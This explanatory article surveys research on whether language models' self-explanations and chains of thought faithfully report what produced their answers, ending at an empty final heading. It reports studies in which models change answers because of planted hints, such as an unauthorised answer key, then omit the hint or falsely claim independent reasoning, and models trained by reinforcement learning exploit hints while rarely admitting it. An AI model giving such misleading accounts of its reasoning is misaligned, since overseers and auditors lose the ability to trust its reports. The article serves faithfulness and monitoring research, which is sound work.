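# Can a language model's explanations of its own answers serve as scaffolds for reasoning?

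## What a model's self-explanation is and what it may be used for

A language model is a program that has learned to continue a passage piece by piece from a very large body of text. It can answer questions and give reasons for its answers. A self-explanation is any account a model generates of why it gives an answer. It may come before or after the answer, and it may be running text or a graph of linked statements.

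People want such accounts for two reasons, and an explanation can serve one well and the other badly. They may want to know how the model arrived at its answer, or they may want a better answer, from the model or from themselves. In the second case the explanation serves as a scaffold, meaning intermediate text or structure intended to help a model or a person reason better at the next step.

### Defeasible reasoning and the glass on the pillow

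Much everyday reasoning is defeasible, which means that the reasoner may have to withdraw a conclusion when new evidence arrives. In *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021) give the example of a drinking glass that fell and the hypothesis that it broke. Learning that the glass fell on a pillow makes the hypothesis much less likely, even though the premise that it fell is still true. Logicians call defeasible reasoning non-monotonic because new premises can undermine a conclusion, whereas a deductive conclusion still follows when premises are added.

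*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger et al., 2020) turned this kind of reasoning into a test. Each item consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a new fact, and the model must label the new fact "strengthens" or "weakens". A strengthener makes the hypothesis more likely, as a stone floor would, and a weakener makes it less likely, as the pillow does. The label records only the direction of the change, so "weakens" is correct for the pillow even though the glass may still break.

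The items extend three older datasets, and researchers still call the three parts by the old names. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, supplies pairs of plain descriptive sentences, SOCIAL judgements about social norms, and ATOMIC commonsense inferences. Together they hold about 231,000 items. The task is not trivial for people either. *Could you give me a hint?* (Madaan, Rajagopal et al., 2021) reports that the majority vote of three human judges matched the reference label on 1,745 of 2,000 items, or 87%. In a harder version, the model has to write the strengthener or weakener itself, and Rudinger et al. found that their models succeeded at most 68% of the time.

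### The forms an explanation takes

A model that has labelled the pillow "weakens" might add, "A pillow cushions the fall." This is a post-hoc explanation, a self-explanation written after the answer is fixed. An older method only highlights words in the question, here presumably "pillow". *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) argues that highlighting is inadequate whenever the answer depends on unstated knowledge. Free text can supply the fact that pillows are soft, which highlighting cannot do because that fact is not in the glass question.

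A chain of thought is reasoning text written before the answer, which the model can read while it produces the answer. For the glass, it might be "A pillow is soft, a soft landing means a weaker shock, and glass breaks from shock, so the answer is 'weakens'." In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such text by placing a few worked examples before the question, eight for most of their arithmetic tests. Many current models need no examples and instead have a thinking mode, in which a model trained to reason at length writes a long chain of thought before replying. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for defeasible reasoning, includes one model, Qwen3-32B, with and without this mode.

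A model in thinking mode often explains its answer twice, first in its long reasoning and then more tidily in its reply to the user. The two explanations can differ. For example, the model may guess in its reasoning and then present the guess as carefully derived. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) therefore uses a judge model to compare them.

The third form is an inference graph, which shows how a new fact affects a hypothesis. Its nodes are events, and its edges mark whether one event helps or hurts another. In the glass example, "it lands on a pillow" hurts "it takes a hard knock", which helps "it breaks". Madaan and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher John Pollock, who used such graphs to analyse defeasible reasoning in people. In their system, one network draws the graph and another chooses the label. The graph is therefore a scaffold in the full sense, but it is a self-explanation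 only if the two networks count as a single system.

These forms appeared in roughly this order. For *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues paid crowd workers to write a reason for each of the roughly 570,000 sentence pairs in SNLI. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls the result the first significant step towards explainable inference of this kind. One of the reasons reads: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The workers saw the correct label before they wrote, so even these human-written reasons justify a given answer. By 2021, Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues had trained a model on about 2,100 existing graphs of everyday processes and used it to generate inference graphs for questions that had none. Intermediate text for the model's own use developed over the same period. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*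 (2022) traces it from "scratchpads", written-out intermediate computations used mainly for programs, to chain-of-thought prompting. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reasoning models that followed, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), as having the chain of thought built in and generating one before every response.

### Why the order matters

A language model writes from left to right, and each new piece of text depends on what already stands there. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable control of mobile networks, gives the usual notation. Let x be the question, t the reasoning text and y the answer. A model that reasons first draws from

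p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t),

so the text comes from the question, and the answer comes from the question and the text together. A model that explains afterwards draws the answer from p(y | x) and only then writes a text to go with it. On paper the two procedures could yield the same pairs of texts and answers. But if somebody replaces the text by a different one, the answer can change only in the procedure where the text comes first.

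Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled their largest models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When they moved the reasoning to after the answer, accuracy fell to about what it was without any reasoning. The models date from 2022 and the test is arithmetic, but the result rules out the explanation that worked examples help only by making relevant knowledge easier for the model to access.

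In the earlier experiment by Camburu and colleagues, putting the explanation first went with lower accuracy but more correct explanations. One model predicted the label and then explained it. Another wrote an explanation, and a separate network chose the label from it without seeing the original sentences. Accuracy was 84.0% with the first model and 81.6% with the second. The researchers graded explanations by hand for only the first hundred test items, and the share that were correct rose from 35% to 50%, or to 64% with a better text generator. They had also selected the first model for its labels and the second for its explanations, so order was not the only difference between the two.

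An explanation written before the answer can influence it, but may not. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a model can hardly give a reason for an answer it hasn't guessed, so a model that explains first must implicitly guess the answer before it writes. They compared a generator that had never seen answers in training with one that had learned to produce answers and reasons jointly. A third model then predicted the answer from the reasons alone. On a set of three-choice commonsense questions, it was correct 53% of the time with the first generator's reasons, 62% with the second's, and 85% with reasons written by people. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for cases in which the model's answer is settled before the chain of thought begins. In these cases, the chain of thought works like a post-hoc explanation even though it comes before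 the answer.

Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer, even when the explanation comes afterward, because the request is part of the prompt. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to doubt that self-explanations describe a decision unaffected by the request.

### Four properties that can come apart

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly reports what produced the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, regardless of what produced the answer. Both definitions follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), though researchers still dispute how to define faithfulness precisely. Consistency is agreement among the parts of an explanation, between an explanation and its answer, or between explanations given for different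 questions. An explanation is useful if a model or person answers better with it than without it.

Three narrower terms are related to faithfulness. Completeness is how fully an explanation covers the factors that influenced the answer. Causal dependence means that changing the written steps would change the answer. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures simulatability using other language models as the observers.

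The glass example shows how an explanation can have any one of the four main properties without the other three. Suppose the model answered "weakens".

- It explains that a pillow cushions the fall. In truth it has only learned that the word "pillow" tends to go with "weakens". On the next question, about a cup, it writes that pillows are too thin to cushion anything. The explanation about the glass is plausible, but it is a false report and it clashes with the one about the cup. It also came too late to improve the answer.
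- The model has picked up two clashing rules, that pillows prevent breakage and that whatever falls breaks. Both played a part, and the former won. If it reports exactly this, the explanation is faithful. It also contradicts itself, convinces nobody and helps nobody.
- It writes that pillows repel glass, that the glass therefore never landed, and that a glass that never lands does not break. Each step fits the next and the last one fits the answer. That is consistency, and there is nothing else to recommend it.
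- A display colours the words that supposedly mattered. When the model is right, the display picks content words at random, perhaps "drinking" on one run and "fell" on another. When the model is wrong, it picks punctuation marks. A user who notices the pattern knows when to trust the model and decides better, although the colours report nothing about how the model decided.

The last case adapts a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg. In their version, the user does better because the content words look more sensible than the punctuation. They warn that any correlation between how convincing an explanation looks and how often the model is right will improve users' decisions, whether or not the explanations are faithful. So if people do better with explanations in an experiment, that is no evidence that the explanations are true reports.

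### Four uses and what each requires

The least demanding use of a self-explanation is to improve the model's own answer. Madaan and colleagues do this by generating an inference graph for a question like the one about the glass and giving it to the network that chooses the label. The explanation only has to come before the answer and raise accuracy. It may completely misdescribe how the model works, and a reader may find it odd. Its quality still matters, since a graph with the wrong events in it can lead the network to the wrong label, and the system includes a component that repairs faulty graphs.

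Explanations can also help a person answer. Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues showed generated graphs as hints to crowd workers who were judging whether new information strengthened or weakened a conclusion. The hints had to be relevant and true of the situation, but they did not have to describe what had gone on inside the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong, so convincing hints help only if wrong answers come with less convincing ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh. In medicine, the model would set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is in tension with this advice. The tension mostly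 disappears if the doctor checks the cited evidence, because the doctor is then relying on that evidence and not on the model's account of itself.

A person may instead want to correct the model by editing its explanation. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, built a system called MERCURIE that allows this. A user describes an error in the explanation graph in ordinary language, for example that two nodes repeat each other, and a second model rewrites the graph. People found it taxing to check whole graphs, so a simple rule-based program produced most of the comments in the experiments. Correction requires causal dependence above all. If the explanation says that the pillow was hard, and a user changes "hard" to "soft", the edit is useless unless it affects the answer. The explanation must also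 be clear and consistent enough for the user to find the mistake. It need not be complete, because a user can usefully fix one step even if the explanation omits other influences.

Auditors want to know why a model answered as it did so that they can find bias, debug a fault or contest a decision. For this, an explanation must be faithful. It must also be fairly complete, because the factor an auditor is looking for may be the one it leaves out. A plausible but unfaithful explanation does harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe what they call possibly the worst case, in which a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

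Researchers often assume that a chain of thought is a true account of the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that 217 rest a central method or a safety claim on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, the estimate was 14 of 35. These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the papers from excerpts. Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought valuable for communication and monitoring, but they ask anyone who presents one as an explanation of the model to test its faithfulness and report the result.

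## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Nobody can check directly whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers test for narrower properties they can observe, and many call those faithfulness too. An explanation can therefore be faithful under one definition but not another.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) writes a measure of faithfulness as F(x, y, e, M), a number that depends on the question x, the answer y, the explanation e and the model M. The measure has to include the model because the same explanation can be faithful for one model and unfaithful for another. Suppose researchers alter one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy so that it treats London as the capital. Both answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "because Berlin is the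 capital" is faithful for the first copy but unfaithful for the second.

### Four definitions

Jacovi and Goldberg adopted accurate report as their definition, meaning that e should match the reasoning process that led M from x to y. If we call that process R(M, x), one could write faithfulness as the closeness of e to R(M, x). But nobody knows how to write down R. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone would compare two of them. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model's learned strategies are spread over billions of computations for every word it writes, and its developers do not understand how it does most of what it does.

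Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is far simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information, and for some inputs the loss will matter. Critics can therefore always find a counterexample, and every method of explanation would fail a yes-or-no standard. They propose asking how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs, and whether that is enough for practical use.

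Causal dependence is easier to test. A researcher can replace the written steps e with altered steps e′ and check whether M(x, e′) differs from M(x, e). This test works only for a chain of thought.

An explanation is complete if it includes every factor that influenced the answer. One common test is to insert a word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation does not mention the word, the explanation fails. Completeness alone is a weak guarantee of faithfulness, since an explanation that listed every word in the question as an influence would pass this test.

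The remaining definition is simulatability, an explanation's predictive value for an observer. Zaman and Srivastava compute it as the observer's accuracy in predicting the model's answer from the question and explanation, minus the accuracy from the question alone. An explanation could score well simply by revealing the answer. Asking the observer to predict the model's answers to related questions is a more demanding test.

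Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it is sound, causally relevant and complete, where "sound" means that the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law. By this definition, a model that makes a reasoning error and honestly reports it counts as unfaithful, which is odd because an auditor would want exactly that report. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a faithful method must be able to explain wrong answers as well as right ones. The data also support treating correctness and faithfulness as separate properties. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual chains of thought, found only a weak association between them, and 185 of 790 correct cases had unfaithful reasoning.

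### Three hard cases

In the first case, a model gives a true reason for its answer but leaves out another influence. When asked about the glass that fell on a pillow, it answers "weakens" and explains that the pillow cushions the fall. The model did use that fact, but the prompt also said that the user expected "weakens", which made the model more likely to give that answer.

In another case, a model has memorised that 91 is not prime. It settles on that answer and then writes a sound proof: 7 × 13 = 91.

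*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers. It looks for features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a meaning. For 36 + 59, one feature works like an entry in a lookup table and adds "something near 36" to "something near 60". Another responds to final digits of 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. These routes run in parallel and together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues cite this as a clear case of an unfaithful explanation.

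| Definition | Omitted remark | Proof of a settled answer | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | Partly faithful | Unfaithful as an account of how the model got the answer | Largely unfaithful |
| Causal dependence | Passes only if the answer needed the pillow step | Fails | Fails |
| Completeness | Fails | Fails, because it omits the memory | Passes for the inputs, fails for the process |
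| Predictive value | Good for questions without such a remark | Good where the model's memory is reliable | Good while the model adds correctly |

Suppose the user's remark would have produced "weakens" by itself. Changing "soft" to "hard" in the chain of thought would then leave the answer unchanged, so the pillow step would fail the test of causal dependence even if the model had used it. Barez and colleagues describe such redundancy inside models, where one route can take over when another is blocked. They cite an experiment in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model didn't need the written step to reach the answer, but the step may still have influenced the answer when it was there.

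The addition case shows that an explanation can cover the whole input without covering the whole process. The schoolbook account mentions every digit of both numbers but leaves out the rough estimate of the total, which is half of the model's method. Predicting the model's answers doesn't expose this omission, because an observer who believes the account and one who knows about the lookup tables will both expect the correct sum. They would disagree only about when the model goes wrong. The proof about 91 has a similar limitation, but unlike with the story about carrying, a reader can use it to check the answer by multiplying, without knowing how the model got it.

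### Do the tests measure faithfulness or self-consistency?

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues from four premises that the usual tests do not measure faithfulness.

1. An explanation is faithful only if it matches the process that produced the answer.
2. The existing tests feed the model specially prepared inputs and compare its outputs. They do not examine its weights or its internal activity.
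3. Different processes can produce the same outputs. A model might compute answers with one part of its network and write explanations with another, and the two might still agree.
4. Nobody has a collection of explanations known to be faithful with which to check the tests. People cannot supply one, since they would first have to know how the model reached its answers.

They conclude that the tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs agree with one another. They consider this necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Even a model that passes may contradict itself after the next edit. They compare such testing to a policeman questioning a suspect for hours, whereas a test of the model's internals would be more like a lie detector.

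The argument depends mostly on the premise that different processes can produce the same outputs. This premise contradicts one of three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests. Under this assumption, which they call the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, we could learn about reasoning from outputs alone. But the addition case is strong evidence against it, since carrying digits and combining two lookup tables give the same sums.

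Some tests of outputs give stronger evidence of faithfulness than others. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) distinguishes two. Let m be an intermediate structure that the model writes, such as an inference graph, and let C(m) be the decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. The model is self-consistent if its answer y equals C(m). The stronger test also replaces m with an altered structure m* and requires the new answer y* to equal C(m*). If someone rewrites the graph so that the pillow makes a hard knock more likely, the answer should switch to "strengthens". A model that took its answer straight from the question would pass the first test but fail the second. The second test still uses only inputs and outputs, but it gives evidence that the intermediate structure affects the answer.

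Given that reply, behavioural tests can measure causal dependence. They still cannot establish accurate report, because an answer can follow the written steps and also depend on something they omit. So Parcalabescu and Frank are right that passing such tests does not establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. But if faithfulness is a matter of degree, a model that passes many varied tests still gives better grounds for trust than one that fails them.

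Failing a faithfulness test does not always show that an explanation is unfaithful, either. Parcalabescu and Frank note that an inserted word may change the answer by shifting the model's attention to other parts of the question. An explanation that names those parts could then be roughly right even though it omits the inserted word.

### CC-SHAP and looking inside the model

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that compares the parts of the question that mattered for the answer with the parts that mattered for the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. For each piece of the input, the method hides various combinations of the other pieces and records how much the piece raises or lowers the probability of the output. The piece's Shapley value is its average effect over these combinations. The number of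 combinations doubles with every additional piece, so the researchers evaluate only a random sample.

Next, they divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, which makes the contributions comparable:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.

An explanation consists of many pieces of text, so CC-SHAP computes these ratios for each piece and averages them. This gives one list of contributions for the answer, C(P), and one for the explanation, C(E). Its score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

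Suppose that "pillow", "fell" and "glass" contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answer. If they contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is about 0.98. If the explanation instead depends mostly on "glass", with contributions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score drops to about 0.33.

CC-SHAP gives a graded score, needs no judge to read the explanation and works for both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. It takes around four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it too measures self-consistency, though they think it comes closer to the model's inner workings. Nobody has to write input edits for CC-SHAP, but it still edits the input by hiding pieces of the question, although Parcalabescu and Frank present it as free of such edits. Hiding pieces produces unnatural text, and a model may react to the unnaturalness.

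*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises the more serious objection that we can know how much each part of the input contributes without knowing what the model computes from it. In the addition case, the digits of 36 and 59 presumably matter for both the sum and the explanation about carrying, so CC-SHAP could be high even though the explanation is false. CC-SHAP can also be too low, because if a model truthfully writes that the colour of the pillow made no difference, the colour matters for the explanation but not for the answer. Matching contributions are therefore not strictly necessary for faithfulness, although Parcalabescu and Frank suppose they are.

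Wang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They record the features active when the model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. Then they remove the shared features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. In five models on four datasets, the overlap between the two runs was generally high, but it was a poor predictor of this causal effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

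This partly meets what Parcalabescu and Frank ask for, but it compares two internal states at the moment of answering, not the written text with the process. It would therefore miss a false sentence in the chain if that sentence left the final state unchanged. The standard of comparison is also a problem, because a model that really works out an answer in writing would probably use some concepts that it does not use when it answers at once.

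### The case against chains of thought and the case against the tests

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. One of their reasons is that the networks behind current models process many things in parallel. For 24 ÷ 3, a network may recall the result, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division all at once. A chain of thought presents one step after another and can follow at most one of these routes, so it tends to omit influences that mattered.

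This argument is stronger against post-hoc explanations than against chains of thought. Claude had already given the sum when it described carrying digits, so the addition case does not show what happens when a model writes out the carrying first and reads it while answering. In a long chain of thought, a written intermediate result can itself be part of the process. The text could then report the sequence of results faithfully without explaining how the model obtained each one. Barez and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that a chain need not match the internal computation one to one. We would then have to measure how often chains leave out something important, because we cannot infer it from the architecture. Their practical demand to test a chain before relying on it still applies.

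One view is that a doctor could use a textbook justification to check a diagnosis even if the model had copied the diagnosis from similar cases in its training data. An objection is that the justification may conceal a systematic bias. Both can be right, because the justification can help the doctor check one diagnosis while concealing a bias that would show only across many.

Herrewijnen and colleagues direct their criticism at the tests. They argue that the three assumptions identified by Jacovi and Goldberg all fail for language models:

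- The model assumption ties the same predictions to the same reasoning, but one model can give different answers and explanations when someone runs it twice on the same input.
- The prediction assumption is that a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly. Removing a comma can change a language model's answer.
- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Models sometimes go on predicting the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment, apparently from what they learned in training.

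They add that prepared inputs may contain patterns that let a model pass a test without revealing its reasoning.

Researchers can address much of this with better experiments. They can run each question many times, and they can compare a meaningful edit with a trivial one, such as a missing comma, to see how much change to expect from noise. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accounting for both the variation between runs and the variation caused by trivial edits. They also give a sentiment example in which a test works. If an explanation credits certain words but the prediction stays the same without them, they grant that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness.

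Herrewijnen and colleagues also leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. But testing whether explanations help an observer predict the model's other answers requires none of the three assumptions. Random variation limits the observer's accuracy both with and without the explanation, so the comparison remains fair. They need some test of this kind, since they say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

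### How well the measures agree

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on eleven models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. For LLaMA 2-7b on e-SNLI questions, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Part of this spread arises because some tests apply to post-hoc explanations and others to chains of thought. But among the chain-of-thought tests, the range was still 1% to 58%. The lowest figure came from a test of whether the model mentions that a suggested answer influenced it, and the highest from a test that inserts a mistake into the reasoning. The first test corresponds to completeness and the second to causal dependence, so their disagreement is unsurprising.

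Disagreement does not show which test is wrong. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) therefore introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a measure prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v).

This requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is already known. Zaman and Srivastava construct such pairs using altered models, like those that treat Berlin or London as the capital of France. The two models in a pair give the same answer for different reasons, so each explanation should be faithful to one model and unfaithful to the other. Random guessing would score 0.5.

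None of the seven measures tested on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, was reliably better than chance across the models and tasks. The most dependable one, which rewords the chain of thought and checks whether the answer stays the same, beat chance significantly in five of eight comparisons. No measure beat chance significantly on questions that required several steps of reasoning. Another measure, which replaces the chain with dots, scored 0.82 with one model on fact-checking questions and 0.28 with the other. Scores for CC-SHAP on chains of thought ranged from 0.32 to 0.94.

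Some measures scored close to zero, far below what guessing would score, because they give only a pass or a fail, and the formula counts it as a failure when both explanations in a pair get the same result. When Zaman and Srivastava changed four of these measures to give graded results, the measures' scores rose sharply, in one case from 0.01 to 0.82.

One weakness of the experiment is that it assumes the alterations worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each altered model assigned the higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation. On the analogy questions, the models did so less than half the time. CC-SHAP's best score comes from those questions, so that score is hard to interpret. The main experiments also used explanations written to fit the alterations, not ones the models wrote themselves. The study is good evidence that these measures are unreliable, but weaker evidence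 about which is best.

Measures agree much more when they score the same intervention. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares three ways of measuring how far an answer shifts after a change to the reasoning, and finds correlations of at least 0.67 for every type of change. This suggests that results under one definition of faithfulness don't depend heavily on the formula used, but it doesn't settle which definition to use. Even closely related measures can disagree, however. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several on two models already ranked by an outside criterion. All of them distinguished the models, but one measure of whether the written reasoning was necessary reversed their order.

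Parcalabescu and Frank also ranked the models by their average score across all the tests, and warned readers to treat the ranking with caution. A chain of thought that affects the answer but omits the influence of a suggestion should pass one test and fail another. Its average score would be middling, even though it would be useful to someone who wants to correct the model by editing its steps, but not to an auditor.

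## Whether explanations mention what swayed the answer

Researchers cannot see everything that influences a model's answer, but they can add one influence themselves, a hint, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Much of the evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful comes from this test.

### How the test works

A researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say A. She then asks the question again with a hint added, such as "A professor believes the answer is B." If the model still answers A, or switches to C or D, she drops the case. If it switches to B, she checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The score is the share of switches to B, or whichever option was hinted, in which it does.

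Suppose she does this with 100 four-option questions. The model keeps its answer on 60, switches to the hinted option on 30 and switches to one of the other two options on 10. Of the 30 explanations for switches to the hinted option, 12 mention the professor, so the raw score is 12/30, or 40%.

Models sometimes change their answer when someone merely asks again, so the hint may not have caused all 30 switches. The 10 switches to options that nobody suggested show roughly how often this happens. They come to about 5 per option, so about 5 of the switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well, and the hint caused the other 25. The corrected score is 12/25, or 48%. In general, if p is the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, q the share on which it switches to some other option, and n the number of options, then

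corrected score = raw score / (1 − q / ((n − 2) · p)).

With p = 0.30, q = 0.10 and n = 4, this again gives 48%. The correction assumes that a model that switches answers by chance is equally likely to pick any of the available options. That is doubtful when the hint points to the right answer, because a model that got a question wrong the first time may get it right the second time regardless of the hint. This is mostly not a problem when the hint points to a wrong answer.

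A low score shows that the explanations are often incomplete, but the reasons they do give may still be true. A high score doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, since a model could mention the professor and make up everything else. The test also covers only the influence that the researcher planted, on questions where it was strong enough to change the answer.

### From biased examples to reasoning models

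Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased the prompt, for instance by making the answers in the worked examples follow a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. On problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the models' answers shifted with the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it. As the post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this rules out the possibility that the question affected the answer only through the written reasoning. If it had, similar reasoning should lead to the same answer, but Turpin and colleagues found sets of similar cases in which the answer depended on a bias that never appeared in the text.

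Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, with questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not obviously explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

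Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the hinted option least often, in 20.2% of hinted runs, and Qwen3.5-27B switched most often, in 44.6%.

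This left 10,276 switches for the five text hints. The sixth hint only reordered the options, so the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had no text to look for. The judge classified 69.7% of the chains of thought as acknowledging the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. Young did not correct for chance switches, which probably makes these figures somewhat too low.

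How often chains of thought acknowledged a hint depended about as much on the kind of hint as on the model. They acknowledged an answer key obtained through unauthorised access in 79.4% of cases, but a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%. For Qwen3.5-27B alone, the rate was 96.4% for a hint about what the automatic grader expected and 24.2% for a professor's opinion. A developer who tested this model only with the grader hint would badly underestimate how often it fails to acknowledge an expert's influence.

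Whether a hint is harmful or helpful may also affect how often a model mentions it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The low figure for helpful hints is harder to interpret, because a model that gets the right answer after such a hint may have worked it out without using the hint.

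Reasoning models generally do better than ordinary ones. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, when the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, while Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary model more than twice its size, scored 43.9%. These scores also depend on how much the model writes, so they don't simply measure how often it mentions the hint.

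### What counts as mentioning the hint

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study but 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and his judge probably accepted more explanations as acknowledging the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young investigates the last reason by applying three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought.

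A search for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", classed 74.4% of the chains as faithful. When a panel of three language models checked the chains that the search missed, the share rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, classed 69.7% as faithful. The search and panel together classed 94.8% of DeepSeek-R1's chains as faithful.

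| Hint | Switched answers | Word search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

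The largest gap is for the professor's opinion. In 883 cases, the search with the panel classed the chain as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Across all cases with the professor's opinion, the two methods agreed 56.5% of the time. They would have agreed about 53.7% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement.

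In a typical disputed explanation, the model notes that the professor suggested B and then claims to have reached B independently after careful analysis. The word search passes the explanation because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 fails it because the text does not present the professor's opinion as a reason. Young considers both readings defensible, and the better choice depends on the use. The mention is enough for an auditor who wants a warning that an outside opinion was present. But the explanation is misleading for someone who wants to know why the model answered B. The model had answered differently before it saw the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false.

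The models' rankings also depend on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the word search and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Young recommends that researchers use at least two classifiers and report the range. He had no human judgements to compare them with, so he could not determine which classifier is most accurate. His figures for the word search alone are also inconsistent. They average about 74% in the breakdown by model but about 82% in the breakdown by hint, although both cover the same cases. The figures in the table above do not have this problem.

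### Thinking text and final answer

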